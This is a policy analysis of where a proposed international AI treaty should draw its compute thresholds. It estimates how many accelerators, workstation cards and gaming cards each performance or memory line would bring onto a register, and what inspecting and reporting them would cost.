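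Nvidia sold about 28,000 A800s in the last quarter of 2022, the quarter the rule appeared. By the time the US government closed the gap a year later, Nvidia had sold most of the 237,000 A800s and H800s in Epoch AI's table. The revised rule dropped the connection test and added one for performance density. Nvidia began shipping the H20 in February 2024, about three months after the revised rule took effect.

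There were no H20s to count in October 2023. From January 2024 to March 2025, Nvidia sold 1.3 million of them, which made up 26% of the accelerators it sold and 4% of their total computing power (author's calculations). The Commerce Department blocked the H20 in April 2025, and sales had nearly stopped by the third quarter. That same month it also blocked AMD's MI308X, another chip made for China, though it is unclear whether AMD ever shipped it in large numbers.

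The 5.1 million chips now below the line are a poor guide to how many would be below it after a treaty took effect. Google did not design the v5e to avoid inspection, and nobody has a reason to do so until a treaty exists. The H20 reached more than a million units when the rule affected only one part of Nvidia's market, whereas a treaty would affect every buyer.

Cost would discourage some of this. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* shows that in late 2024 the H20 offered about a third as much TPP per dollar as the H100. Chinese companies accepted this because they could not legally buy the H100. Under a treaty, a company could buy an H100 and accept inspection, so few would pay three times as much for the same performance to avoid it.

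A chip designed to stay below 4,800 TPP could be much cheaper. Google's v6e provides about 3.6 TPP per dollar, according to Epoch AI, so a smaller chip at the same rate would reach 4,800 for about $1,300 (author's calculation: 4,800 ÷ 3.6). Four such chips could replace one v6e with some computing power to spare, though they would need more servers and connections. The US density tests would cover such a chip, but a treaty that copied only the 4,800 threshold would not.

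At the average price per unit of performance for new accelerators, a TPP of 4,800 cost about $8,600 in early 2023 and $3,400 in late 2025. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, it will cost about $1,500 by late 2027 (author's calculations). A fixed line would then cover chips that small companies and university departments can easily afford, so inspectors would have more small sites to visit.

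### Why the H20 is more useful than its TPP suggests

An H20 has 15% of the TPP of an H100. TPP is a fair measure for training because, as Epoch AI notes, training is usually limited by arithmetic speed rather than memory speed. About 870 H20s would match the 130 H100s that can complete a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training run in 90 days (author's calculation), although connecting more chips would reduce efficiency somewhat.

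When a chip runs a finished model, by contrast, memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip can read from memory) often limits its speed. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the numbers that make up the model from memory. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed but gave it a bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for a standard H100.

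Take a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, which occupies 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read it 57 times per second and an H100 48 times, so for a single user the H20 is about 19% faster. The H20 loses this advantage when a chip serves many users at once, because one reading of the model then produces a token for each of them:

| Users served at once | H20 (tokens per second) | H100 (tokens per second) |
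|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 37 | 2,100 | 1,800 |
| 295 | 2,100 | 14,100 |

*Author's calculations of the theoretical maximum, at two operations per parameter per token. They leave out the memory needed for each user's conversation, which in practice limits the number of users, especially on the H100 with its 80 gigabytes of memory.*

The H20 reaches its maximum arithmetic speed when serving about 37 users at once, and the H100 when serving about 295. An H20 can therefore do more work than an H100 or less than a sixth as much, depending on how its owner uses it.

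Chinese purchases are consistent with this. A 910B cost about $15,000 and an H20 $12,000. The 910B had more than twice the TPP, yet Chinese companies bought 1.5 million H20s and about 600,000 910Bs. Nvidia's software and Huawei's limited production probably explain part of the difference. A treaty that only restricts training could leave out the H20 without becoming much weaker, but one that also limits how many AI agents a country can run would need a bandwidth threshold as well as the TPP threshold.

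### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

A small change in the US rules in January 2026 could move almost a million covered chips. Before then, the Commerce Department normally refused export licenses for chips such as Nvidia's H200. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) now reviews applications case by case for chips below limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, and names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The TPP limit of 21,000 is less than half a percent above the MI325X's TPP of about 20,900 (author's calculation from Epoch AI's speeds).

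The conditions require Chinese buyers to screen their own customers and an independent laboratory in the United States to test the product, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the change applies only to exports from the United States. The government will still normally refuse applications to ship the chips from other countries or transfer them within China.

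Sales of each chip to China also cannot exceed half of its US sales. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates how many chips this cap allows. It starts from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million Hopper chips and assumes that 2 million were H200s and that 85% of those went to American customers. On these assumptions, the cap would allow sales of 850,000 H200s to China. Including the MI325X raises the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s.

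An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so this quota has four times the computing power of all the H20s ever sold. It would increase the computing power China had in late 2025, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, by half (author's calculations). CNAS put the quota at roughly twice China's expected chip production for 2026. Epoch AI later forecast higher production for Huawei, which would make the quota about equal to one year of Huawei's output.

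The estimate is a ceiling on sales under the cap, and actual sales could be far lower. Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents in January that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told companies to buy them only when necessary. Nvidia had also largely moved on from the H200. It sold only about 127,000 Hopper chips in the third quarter of 2025, and its suppliers had little spare capacity. The quota could also rise. CNAS estimates that it would reach 2.3 million H200-equivalents if the US government licensed every chip that meets the new technical limits, including the H100. The administration can also approve sales above the cap.

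The January rule left the 4,800 line in place. An H200 still needs a license, and a treaty with a threshold at 4,800 would cover it in either country. But if the treaty covered only the chips that the United States restricts, a change in US policy could remove hundreds of thousands of them from the register. The treaty would need its own threshold and its own procedure for changing it.

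## A memory line that covers workstation cards

A threshold based on speed cannot cleanly separate professional graphics cards from gaming cards, because Nvidia builds its best cards of both kinds on the same chip. Memory separates them much better. A threshold of 80 gigabytes (GB) would have covered about 80,000 workstation cards by September 2026, and one of 48 GB about 350,000. The export-control line would have covered 23 to 25 million accelerators by then, so either memory line would add less than 2% to the register, though the number of sites to inspect would grow far more.

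### One chip, two kinds of card

Workstation cards are graphics cards that engineers and film studios use, and they come with drivers for professional software. Researchers also run AI models on them. Nvidia's fastest workstation card in 2025 was the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. PNY, which sells the card, promotes it for language models and AI agents as well as film and 3D work in its data sheet, *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition*.

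| | H100 | RTX PRO 6000 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main market | Data centers | Workstations | Gaming computers |
| TPP | 15,824 | 8,061 | 6,704 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 | 32 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 3,350 | 1,792 | 1,792 |
| Price | About $34,000 at launch | $7,600 on pre-order, $16,000 in August 2026 | $1,999 at launch, over $4,000 in August 2026 |

*The TPPs of the two cards are the author's calculations from Nvidia's dense 16-bit speeds: 503.8 × 16 and 419 × 16. The August 2026 prices are from TechSpot.*

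The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, is only 20% faster than the RTX 5090 but has three times the memory. A TPP line of 7,000 would narrowly separate the two, since even the low-power Max-Q version of the RTX PRO 6000 has a TPP of 7,022. But that line would exempt Nvidia's previous top workstation card, the RTX 6000 Ada, which is slower than the RTX 5090.

If a treaty applied the export-control line to every chip, it would cover the RTX 5090 and the older RTX 4090, which has a TPP of 5,285 (author's calculation: 330.3 × 16), as well as accelerators. The count of 14.4 million chips above the line in late 2025 includes only accelerators, so it leaves out both cards.

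The cards do differ in speed when they multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in a 32-bit format. Training normally uses this format, which is more accurate than a 16-bit one. Nvidia lists the RTX 5090 at 209.5 trillion operations per second with 32-bit sums, half its speed with 16-bit sums, while the RTX PRO 6000 keeps its full 503.8 trillion. TPP doesn't reflect this difference because it uses a chip's highest score. A treaty could use the speed with 32-bit sums instead, but both cards contain the same silicon, so inspectors would have to trust that nobody could remove the limit on the gaming card.

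### Testing lines at 48, 80 and 96 GB

| Card | Kind | Memory (GB) | TPP | Memory lines that cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | Workstation | 96 | 8,061 | 48, 80 and 96 GB |
| RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q | Workstation | 96 | 7,022 | 48, 80 and 96 GB |
| RTX PRO 5500 | Workstation | 84 | Probably below 4,800 | 48 and 80 GB |
| RTX PRO 5000, larger version | Workstation | 72 | 4,128 | 48 GB |
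| RTX PRO 5000, smaller version | Workstation | 48 | 4,128 | 48 GB |
| RTX 6000 Ada | Workstation | 48 | 5,828 | 48 GB |
| RTX A6000 | Workstation | 48 | 2,478 | 48 GB |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 32 | 6,704 | None |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 24 | 5,285 | None |
| RTX 5080 | Gaming | 16 | 3,602 | None |

*TPPs are the author's calculations from Nvidia's published speeds. Each line covers cards with at least that much memory.*

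All three lines exempt every gaming card in the table, but the 48 GB line may soon cover some. The RTX 5090 has sixteen 2 GB memory modules. Nvidia already uses 3 GB modules in the RTX PRO 5500, and sixteen of those would give a gaming card exactly 48 GB (author's calculation).

The choice between 80 and 96 GB mainly affects the RTX PRO 5500, which Nvidia introduced in September 2026. It has the same chip configuration as the RTX 5090 and 84 GB of memory, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. One American reseller listed it at $17,999. It would need a US license for export to China if it ran at the RTX 5090's full speed. Press reports describe it as export-compliant, so Nvidia has probably kept its TPP below 4,800. In that case, a treaty with only the export-control line would not cover it.

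Nvidia could also get the card under an 80 GB line fairly easily. Removing two of its 28 memory modules would leave 78 GB, only 7% less (author's calculation). Because Nvidia sells the same silicon with 32, 84 or 96 GB, the treaty would have to apply its memory line to finished cards. A workshop that could solder on larger modules could turn an exempt card into a covered one after the card left the factory.

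Memory is a poor substitute for speed as a test for accelerators. Google's TPU v6e has 32 GB, so all three memory lines would miss it, although it accounted for 12% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. The two tests work better together. A treaty could cover any chip with a TPP of at least 10,000 or at least 80 GB of memory. That rule would exempt every gaming card in the table, regardless of how its maker markets it. It would also cover the H20, which has 96 GB, and Huawei's Ascend 950, which the H100 line misses. The 1.5 million H20s already sold would add far more chips to the register than all the workstation cards would.

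### Desktop computers with shared memory

In some desktop computers, the main processor and the graphics processor share one large pool of memory. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small AI computer launched in 2025, has 128 GB, and Apple offered its 2025 Mac Studio with up to 512 GB. Some laptops have 128 GB too. A treaty threshold defined only as "80 GB of memory" would cover all of these, along with many ordinary servers whose processors have hundreds of gigabytes attached.

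These machines can hold a large model but run it slowly. The DGX Spark reads its memory at 273 GB per second, compared with 1,792 GB per second for the RTX PRO 6000. Running an 8-bit model with 70 billion parameters for one user, the Spark could produce at most about four tokens per second and the RTX PRO 6000 about 26. The Spark's TPP is only about 2,000 (author's calculations; the TPP is derived from an advertised 1,000 trillion sparse 4-bit operations per second).

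Drafters could exempt them by counting only memory that a chip can read at 1,000 GB per second or more. The RTX PRO 5500, at 1,398 GB per second, would stay on the register. The Mac Studio reaches 819, so a somewhat faster successor could cross the line, and drafters would have to decide whether to cover it.

Without such a test, nobody could predict how long the register would be, because neither Apple nor Nvidia publishes sales by memory size. Even if just 100,000 of these computers had 80 GB or more, they would outnumber the workstation cards with that much memory.

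### How many cards each line adds

Public data do not show how many workstation cards have a given amount of memory. Jon Peddie Research, which published *Workstation volume shows robust gains in the fourth quarter of 2025*, sells a breakdown of workstation graphics chips by product class, and Nvidia could provide exact numbers. Without those data, revenue and price give a rough figure.

Nvidia earned about $1.9 billion a year from professional visualization. CG Channel's *NVIDIA unveils Blackwell RTX PRO GPUs with up to 96GB VRAM* lists the RTX 6000 Ada's launch price as $6,799. If a quarter of the revenue came from cards with at least 48 GB, sold at that price, Nvidia would sell about 70,000 of them a year, and 350,000 would be in use assuming a five-year life. The quarter is a guess. With a share of a tenth, 140,000 cards would be in use, and with half, 700,000. Even if all the revenue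 came from these cards, only 1.4 million would be in use (author's calculations).

The estimate assumes steady sales, which is roughly right for the latest year. GfxSpeak's *The workstation market softens in Q2’26* (2026) reports that workstation shipments in the second quarter were 2.3% lower than a year earlier. Nvidia earns less per card than the shop price, which probably makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out Nvidia's 48 GB data-center cards, such as the L40, and probably the Server Edition of the RTX PRO 6000.

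The only workstation cards on sale by September 2026 that a memory line of 80 or 96 GB would cover were versions of the RTX PRO 6000, which Nvidia launched in April 2025. If they made up a quarter of the revenue over a year and a half, at $8,500 per card, Nvidia sold about 84,000 of them. The same alternative guesses of one tenth and one half of the revenue give 34,000 and 168,000 cards (author's calculations).

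The 80 GB line could cover far more cards in 2027. Chinese companies have ordered more than six million RTX PRO 5500s, half of them for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to anonymous sources in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). One source said Nvidia could make at most three million in 2027. Another said buyers might get only 5–10% of what they ordered, which would be 300,000 to 600,000 cards (author's calculation). Three million cards with a TPP just under 4,800 would have the processing power of about 0.9 million H100s, roughly the same as Huawei's entire 2026 output. A 96 GB line would cover none of these cards.

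### Sites grow faster than chips

Workstation cards usually sit in small groups. *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition 96GB*, by the workstation builder Puget Systems, recommends the standard version for machines with one card, or two in special cases. Nvidia says the Max-Q version allows up to four. An engineering firm, university department or small studio might therefore have one to eight cards at an address, though nobody has published a survey.

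| | 80 or 96 GB line | 48 GB line |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation cards, September 2026 | 84,000 | 350,000 |
| Sites, at eight cards each | 10,500 | 43,750 |
| Sites, at one card each | 84,000 | 350,000 |
| Register filings (hours per year) | 21,000–166,000 | 87,000–693,000 |
| Inspectors for one-day yearly visits | 210–1,680 | 875–7,000 |

*Author's calculations, using the central estimates of cards in use, four filings of 29.7 minutes per site and 50 field days per inspector.*

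Every accelerator sold by September 2026 could fit in at most about 2,100 data centers of typical size. The 48 GB line would therefore lengthen the export-control register by about 1.5% but increase the number of sites at least twentyfold. Even if large studios and universities held half of the cards in a few places, the other half would occupy more than 20,000 sites.

Inspectors would not have to visit all 350,000 cards. If they chose chips in proportion to computing power, the cards would matter little, because at an average TPP of 5,000 they equal only about 110,000 H100s. Detecting missing chips equivalent to 10,000 H100s would take about 33 extra checks, and detecting the equivalent of 130 would take about 2,500 (author's calculations, with a 5% chance of missing the violation). Tens of thousands of owners who have never dealt with an arms inspector would still have to do the paperwork.

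A company listed in Shenzhen disclosed an order for 20,000 RTX PRO 5500s (Kwon 2026, *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*). Inspectors could check a fleet that size much as they would check accelerators, so a treaty could reduce the work by exempting owners of fewer than, say, eight cards. A violator could then spread cards among many nominal owners, but would have to bring them together, or link them over a network, to train a large model.

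### What the cards can do

The case for covering workstation cards is that a few of them can hold a very large model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 336 GB at 4 bits each. Four Max-Q cards have 384 GB, so the model fits in one desktop computer. It would need eleven RTX 5090s (author's calculations). Someone could therefore use a single workstation to run a model of this size that a treaty restricts to certain users, or a stolen one that the treaty bans.

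Training a model takes much more memory than running it. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so one 96 GB card can train a model of up to about 6 billion parameters, and an RTX 5090 can train one of up to about 2 billion (author's calculation). Anyone training a larger model has to split it among several cards, which must then constantly exchange results.

Opponents of a memory line can point to how slowly workstation cards exchange data. The RTX PRO 6000 communicates through PCI Express 5.0, the standard slot in a desktop computer, at about 128 GB per second counting both directions, while an H100 has a special link that reaches 900 GB per second. The workstation cards therefore spend more of a large training run waiting for data from each other. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese buyers plan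 to use their cards mainly to run finished models, which fits this limitation.

How much protection the slow links give depends on the size of the forbidden training run:

| Utilization | RTX PRO 6000s for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days | Cost at $16,000 each | RTX PRO 6000s for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 255 | $4.1 million | 25,500 |
| 25% | 511 | $8.2 million | 51,100 |
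| 10% | 1,276 | $20.4 million | 127,600 |

*Author's calculations at 8 bits. The cost excludes servers, networking and electricity.*

Slow links between cards would not stop a run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Even at 10% utilization, the run would need only 1,276 RTX PRO 6000s, which a wealthy company could afford and which is under 2% of the estimated number in use. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at the same utilization would need more of these cards than the central estimate of how many exist.

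## A line low enough to cover gaming cards

A treaty that applied the export-control line of 4,800 TPP to every kind of chip would cover about 3 million gaming cards as well as the accelerators. A line of 2,400 would cover about 24 million gaming cards, and a line of 1,600 about 58 million. Most of these cards are in private homes, so the treaty body would have to deal with millions of individual owners, few of whom have any connection with AI.

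### Which cards each line covers

Nvidia advertises the speed of its gaming cards in "AI TOPS", or trillions of AI operations per second. NVIDIA's *Compare GeForce Graphics Cards* gives this figure for every desktop card in its last two generations, the RTX 40 and RTX 50 series. The advertised speeds assume sparse arithmetic, which TPP excludes, so the dense speed is half as high. The RTX 50 cards reach their top speed with 4-bit numbers and the RTX 40 cards with 8-bit numbers:

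RTX 5090: 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704

RTX 4080: 780 ÷ 2 × 8 = 3,120

Only two Nvidia gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, are above 4,800, but a drafter who forgot to halve the advertised speeds would count eight.

AMD publishes dense speeds for most of its cards. It lists the RX 9070 XT, its fastest current gaming card, at 779 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 3,116.

| TPP | Nvidia RTX 50 series | Nvidia RTX 40 series | AMD |
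|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | 5090 (6,704) | 4090 (5,285) | None |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 5080 (3,602), 5070 Ti (2,812) | 4080 SUPER (3,344), 4080 (3,119), 4070 Ti SUPER (2,824), 4070 Ti (2,566) | RX 9070 XT (3,116) |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | 5070 (1,976) | 4070 SUPER (2,272), 4070 (1,866) | RX 9070 (2,330), RX 7900 XTX (1,965), RX 9060 XT (1,640) |
| Below 1,600 | 5060 Ti (1,518), 5060 (1,228), 5050 (842) | 4060 Ti (1,412), 4060 (968) | RX 9060 (1,372) |

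*Author's calculations from the makers' published speeds, except for the RX 7900 XTX.*

The figure for the RX 7900 XTX, from AMD's previous generation, is less certain because it uses a speed of 122.8 trillion 16-bit operations per second reported by 3DTested, a review site.

The 4,800 line falls in a wide gap between cards, since the RTX 5080 is 25% below it. The lower lines are much closer to existing cards. AMD's RX 9060 XT is only 2.5% above 1,600, and its RX 9070 is 3% below 2,400. AMD could move either card across the nearby line with a small change in clock speed.

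The gap at 4,800 may not last. The RTX 5080 is 15% faster than the RTX 4080, and two more gains of that size would bring a successor to 4,804. The RTX 4080 was 64% faster than the RTX 3080, and a single gain that large would take the RTX 5080's successor well past 4,800 (author's calculations from the speeds in Nvidia's architecture paper). A fixed line would then cover a much more common type of card.

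A treaty could also end up with the 1,600 line by accident. The US density tests start at that level, and many gaming cards are exempt only because of the marketing test. The RTX 4070 has a density of 6.3 and the RTX 5070 has 7.5, both above the 5.92 limit (author's calculations: 1,866 ÷ 294.5 and 1,976 ÷ 263). If drafters copied the technical tests but not the marketing test, the treaty would cover both cards.

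### From survey shares to numbers of cards

Nvidia and AMD do not publish sales by model. The best public substitute is the monthly hardware survey from Steam, Valve's large online store for computer games. In the September 2026 survey, 0.65% of computers had an RTX 4090 and 0.38% had an RTX 5090 (Steam, 2026).

These percentages include laptops and computers without a graphics card. Desktop cards named in the survey add up to 66.45% of computers, so the two models make up 1.03 ÷ 66.45, or 1.6%, of desktop cards. The number of cards above a line is then

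cards above the line = cards in use × (share of covered models ÷ share of all desktop cards)

With 200 million cards in use, this gives 3.1 million above 4,800. Peddie (2026), in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, forecasts 193 million cards in use at the end of 2030. If the installed base shrinks until then by 2.5% a year, the rate Peddie gives for the market, it would be about 214 million at the end of 2026 (author's calculation), which supports the estimate of 200 million.

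Steam's January survey gives a second set of shares:

| Line (TPP) | Share of desktop cards, January 2026 | Share of desktop cards, September 2026 | Cards in use (millions) | Range (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 3.3 | 2.5–4.3 |
| 2,400 | 10.8% | 13.3% | 24 | 17–32 |
| 1,600 | 25.5% | 32.8% | 58 | 41–79 |

*Author's calculations. The fourth column applies the average of the two surveys to 200 million cards. The range combines the lower share with 160 million cards and the higher share with 240 million. The 1,600 row includes the older RTX 3080, 3080 Ti and 3090, which have TPPs of about 1,900 to 2,300.*

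Adding gaming cards above 4,800 would lengthen the export-control register of 23 to 25 million accelerators by about 14%. Adding those above 2,400 would double it, and adding those above 1,600 would more than triple it. The two lower thresholds would also add older accelerators, up to about 3.6 million at 2,400 and 5 million at 1,600.

The table excludes laptops. About 14% of the computers in the September survey had a graphics chip made for laptops. A treaty that regulates chips would have to cover the faster laptop chips too, or its drafters would have to explain why soldered chips should be exempt.

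### How the survey could mislead

Taking part in the Steam survey is voluntary, and Digital Trends suspects that some of the monthly changes come from sampling different computers. Khan (2026), in *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals NVIDIA RTX 5070 Share Grew by 228%*, reports that the RTX 5070's share rose from 2.87% in January to 9.42% in February. That increase would equal about 20 million more RTX 5070s in one month (author's calculation), while card makers shipped 12.5 million cards of all models in the second quarter.

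The likely cause is a change in who answered the survey. The RTX 5070 led in February and again in September, and Schräer (2026), in *GeForce RTX 5070 ist wieder beliebteste Steam-GPU*, notes that the number of Chinese participants changed unusually sharply in both months. In September the share of computers set to Simplified Chinese rose by 7.4 points to 31.4%. The mix of languages was stable in November, when the RTX 5070's share was 3.68%, down from 5.86% in September. Replacing the card's September share with its November share lowers the September count at 1,600 from 66 million to 61 million (author's calculation), which is closer to the average in the table.

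The count at 2,400 leaves out the RX 9070 XT because the January survey did not list it by name, although it had a 1.35% share in September. Adding it at that share would raise the January count from about 22 million to about 25 million (author's calculation).

Two larger biases can't be corrected with public data. Steam surveys people who play games, but some of the world's graphics cards are slow ones in office computers. If those make up a fifth of all cards, every count in the table is 25% too high (author's calculation: 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). But cards bought for AI work probably never run Steam, so the survey misses them. Every 100,000 such cards would add 3% to the count at 4,800 but less than half a percent at 2,400. The true number of RTX 4090s and 5090s could therefore be higher than the survey suggests, even if the other two counts are too high.

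### Gaming cards as a substitute for accelerators

A treaty might cover gaming cards because someone could collect enough of them to train a forbidden model. A single RTX 5090 working at 8 bits and 50% utilization would take 76 years to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and about nine months to reach the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP at which the draft requires approval. But 307 of them could reach the higher limit in 90 days. At the August 2026 price of just over $4,000 each, they would cost about $1.2 million. Training that adds up its results in the more accurate 32-bit format would take 614 cards, because Nvidia halves the speed of its gaming cards in that format (author's calculations). Slow connections between the cards would raise the number further.

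The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examined this kind of substitution on a national scale. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, written before 2025, simulates Chinese efforts to stockpile high-end gaming cards up to 2035. It combines the simulations with interviews of experts on distributed computing and a review of the technical literature. There are three scenarios:

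| Scenario | How the cards are acquired | IAPS's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Legal imports, kept small enough not to provoke stricter export controls | Likely, if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly succeed and policy on gaming cards does not change |
| Massive investment | Very large legal imports with broad access to the market | Implausible, because the US would react; serves as an upper limit |
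| Improved enforcement | Fewer legal imports, supplemented by smuggling | Shows what better policy could achieve |

The simulations suggest that a well-funded effort could build a supercomputer of hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to roughly a third. One million cards would equal about 30% of all the RTX 4090s and 5090s estimated to be in use in 2026 (author's calculation).

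IAPS estimated that data-center chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. But a high-end gaming card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-center chip and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar, which could make up for the slower training. Other obstacles included driver software, the physical shape of the cards and Nvidia's license terms, which forbid using many of them in data centers. IAPS judged that a serious engineering effort could overcome these.

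The stockpile would have been enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computing power as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. It would not have kept China level with the leading American companies, and it would have provided at most a fifth of the computing power that IAPS expected from China's own AI chips. Whether the stockpile was worth building depended mainly on those chips, because a good domestic supply would leave little reason to buy gaming cards except in the short term.

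Several of these assumptions have changed. The price advantage of gaming cards has shrunk. At $4,000 for an RTX 5090, a TPP of 4,800 costs about $2,900 (author's calculation: 4,000 × 4,800 ÷ 6,704), compared with $3,400 for the average new accelerator in late 2025. The gap in speed has grown faster than the study expected, at least on paper. Nvidia's B300 performs 5.4 times as many dense 8-bit operations per second as the RTX 5090, compared with 2.4 times for the H100 (author's calculation). China also has more alternatives, including more chips from Huawei and, if both governments allow it, the H200.

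However, there is still demand for graphics cards in Chinese AI. IAPS drew on press reports of workshops that added memory to gaming cards or rebuilt them to fit into servers, and of resellers who stockpiled them. The Chinese orders for millions of RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards in 2026 are a more recent sign of demand. This evidence shows that Chinese companies will buy graphics cards in bulk when better chips are scarce, but not that anyone has trained a leading model on gaming cards.

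### Declaring a card at home

The MIRI draft's rules make sense for a data center but very little sense for a household. The owner of a single RTX 4090 would have to file a declaration, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving the computer to a new apartment. At 29.7 minutes per filing, the owners of 3.3 million cards would spend 6.5 million hours a year on paperwork, about 110 times as much as the operators of 30,000 data centers would.

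| | 4,800 line | 2,400 line | 1,600 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards | 3.3 million | 24 million | 58 million |
| Register filings (hours per year) | 6.5 million | 48 million | 115 million |
| Resale records (hours per year) | 33,000 | 240,000 | 580,000 |
| Inspectors for one visit a year to each card | 8,300 | 60,000 | 145,000 |
| Cards that the IAEA's yearly field days could reach | 3.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

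*Author's calculations. They assume one card per home, one resale in a card's five-year life, 3 minutes per resale record, eight homes visited per day and 50 field days per inspector. The last row uses the 14,000 days that IAEA inspectors spent in the field in 2023.*

Even the 4,800 line would require about 30 times as many inspectors as the IAEA had in 2021. The assumption of eight homes a day is optimistic, because people are often out when an inspector visits.

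It would take less time to have each owner fill in a three-minute online form once. Registering every card above 4,800 this way would take 165,000 hours. But the register would soon be wrong, because people sell their old cards online, give them to relatives, or leave them in a drawer. Card makers print serial numbers on their cards, but no public register links those numbers to owners, so the treaty body would have to build one from scratch and rely on owners to keep it up to date.

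Random sampling would take a manageable number of checks, but it would not solve this. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of 307 missing RTX 5090s in a register of 3.3 million cards, inspectors would need about 32,000 checks, which eighty inspectors could do in a year. But if one entry in ten were out of date for innocent reasons, they would find about 3,200 missing cards, and only about three would belong to the violator (author's calculations). Inspectors would have no easy way to tell which three, because a student who sold a card for cash two years ago probably has no record of the sale, whereas a data center can show repair records for a missing chip.

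Home visits would also face legal limits. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) that a housing inspector needs a warrant if the resident refuses entry. A judge can issue one under general standards for an area, without evidence against the particular home, so routine inspections are possible but slow. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the home and private life, and a government must show that any interference has a legal basis and is necessary. Arms control treaties already accommodate such limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, permits short-notice inspections almost anywhere in a member state, but lets the government take its constitutional limits on searches into account when it grants access.

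Governments with weaker protections could open homes to inspectors more easily, so the same treaty duty would be enforced unevenly. The register would also be sensitive, because it would hold the names and addresses of millions of private people, which EU law treats as personal data. Burglars could use a leaked copy to find cards worth $4,000. Remote location checks would spare people the visits, but the treaty body would then be tracking privately owned computers.

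### Reporting by makers and bulk buyers

A treaty could get much of the useful information without involving households. Nvidia, AMD and Intel account for nearly all gaming graphics chips. If each reported its shipments by model every month, the filings would take about 18 hours a year in total (author's calculation: 3 × 12 × 29.7 minutes). The reports would replace the survey-based estimates above with a real count and quickly reveal any sudden, large increase in one country's or distributor's purchases of top cards, but they would not show where individual cards are.

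Reports on large orders would come closer to that. Suppose sellers had to report any buyer, other than a shop or distributor, who ordered 50 or more cards above 4,800. If these cards last five years, owners replace about 660,000 a year. If 5% of those went to bulk buyers in lots of 50, inspectors would have 660 reports to examine (author's calculation). The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody publishes such a figure. An inspectorate could look into several hundred orders a year, and each would be a better lead than a randomly chosen home.

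Buyers could avoid reporting by splitting their orders. Someone who wants 307 RTX 5090s could buy them through seven people who each order fewer than 50. A reporting limit of ten cards would raise that to 35 people, but would also catch more schools, internet cafes and small studios. Second-hand cards would escape the rule unless it also applied to dealers in used hardware. A patient buyer could therefore still collect a few hundred cards unnoticed, but the hundreds of thousands in the IAPS scenarios would be much harder to hide.

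IAPS recommends similar duties for US export controls. Exporters would have to check their customers carefully and avoid distributors whose cards are likely to end up in data centers. Makers would void the warranty and refuse software support for gaming cards used in data centers in countries subject to the controls. A large user depends on support and replacements more than a gamer does, so losing them would hurt a stockpiler, while ordinary buyers would be unaffected. Losing them would not stop a state-backed project that can repair its own cards.

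### Whether a treaty should cover gaming cards

One of the people who drafted the MIRI treaty expects it to control some powerful desktop cards, at least those that Nvidia markets for AI. The drafter would accept a ban on the very best gaming cards but thinks a ban on ordinary laptops would be extremely burdensome or impossible. The drafter holds these views tentatively and would leave the exact definition of an AI chip to the treaty's technical body. An H100 has 2.4 times the TPP of an RTX 5090 (author's calculation), which supports the technical part of the argument because the difference is too small to treat only the H100 as dangerous.

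IAPS advised the US government to keep separating chips by whether their makers design or market them for data centers, at least for now. It reasoned that chip designers can work around almost any technical definition, and it knew of no proposal that was good enough. It still wanted a technical definition to replace the distinction eventually. It also wanted the government to refuse export exceptions for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads.

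Both positions leave room to control the best cards, and neither would regulate ordinary ones. They differ mainly in who decides. The US government can keep the distinction vague because it can reclassify a particular card the next day. But parties to a treaty would have to agree on each change, and a country whose companies make a borderline card would have a strong incentive to call it a gaming product.

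A TPP line of 4,800 would avoid that argument today, because it separates two models from all the others. It would still bring the private owners of about 3 million cards under the treaty. If only makers and bulk buyers had duties above that line, the treaty could cover the top gaming cards without sending inspectors to private homes.

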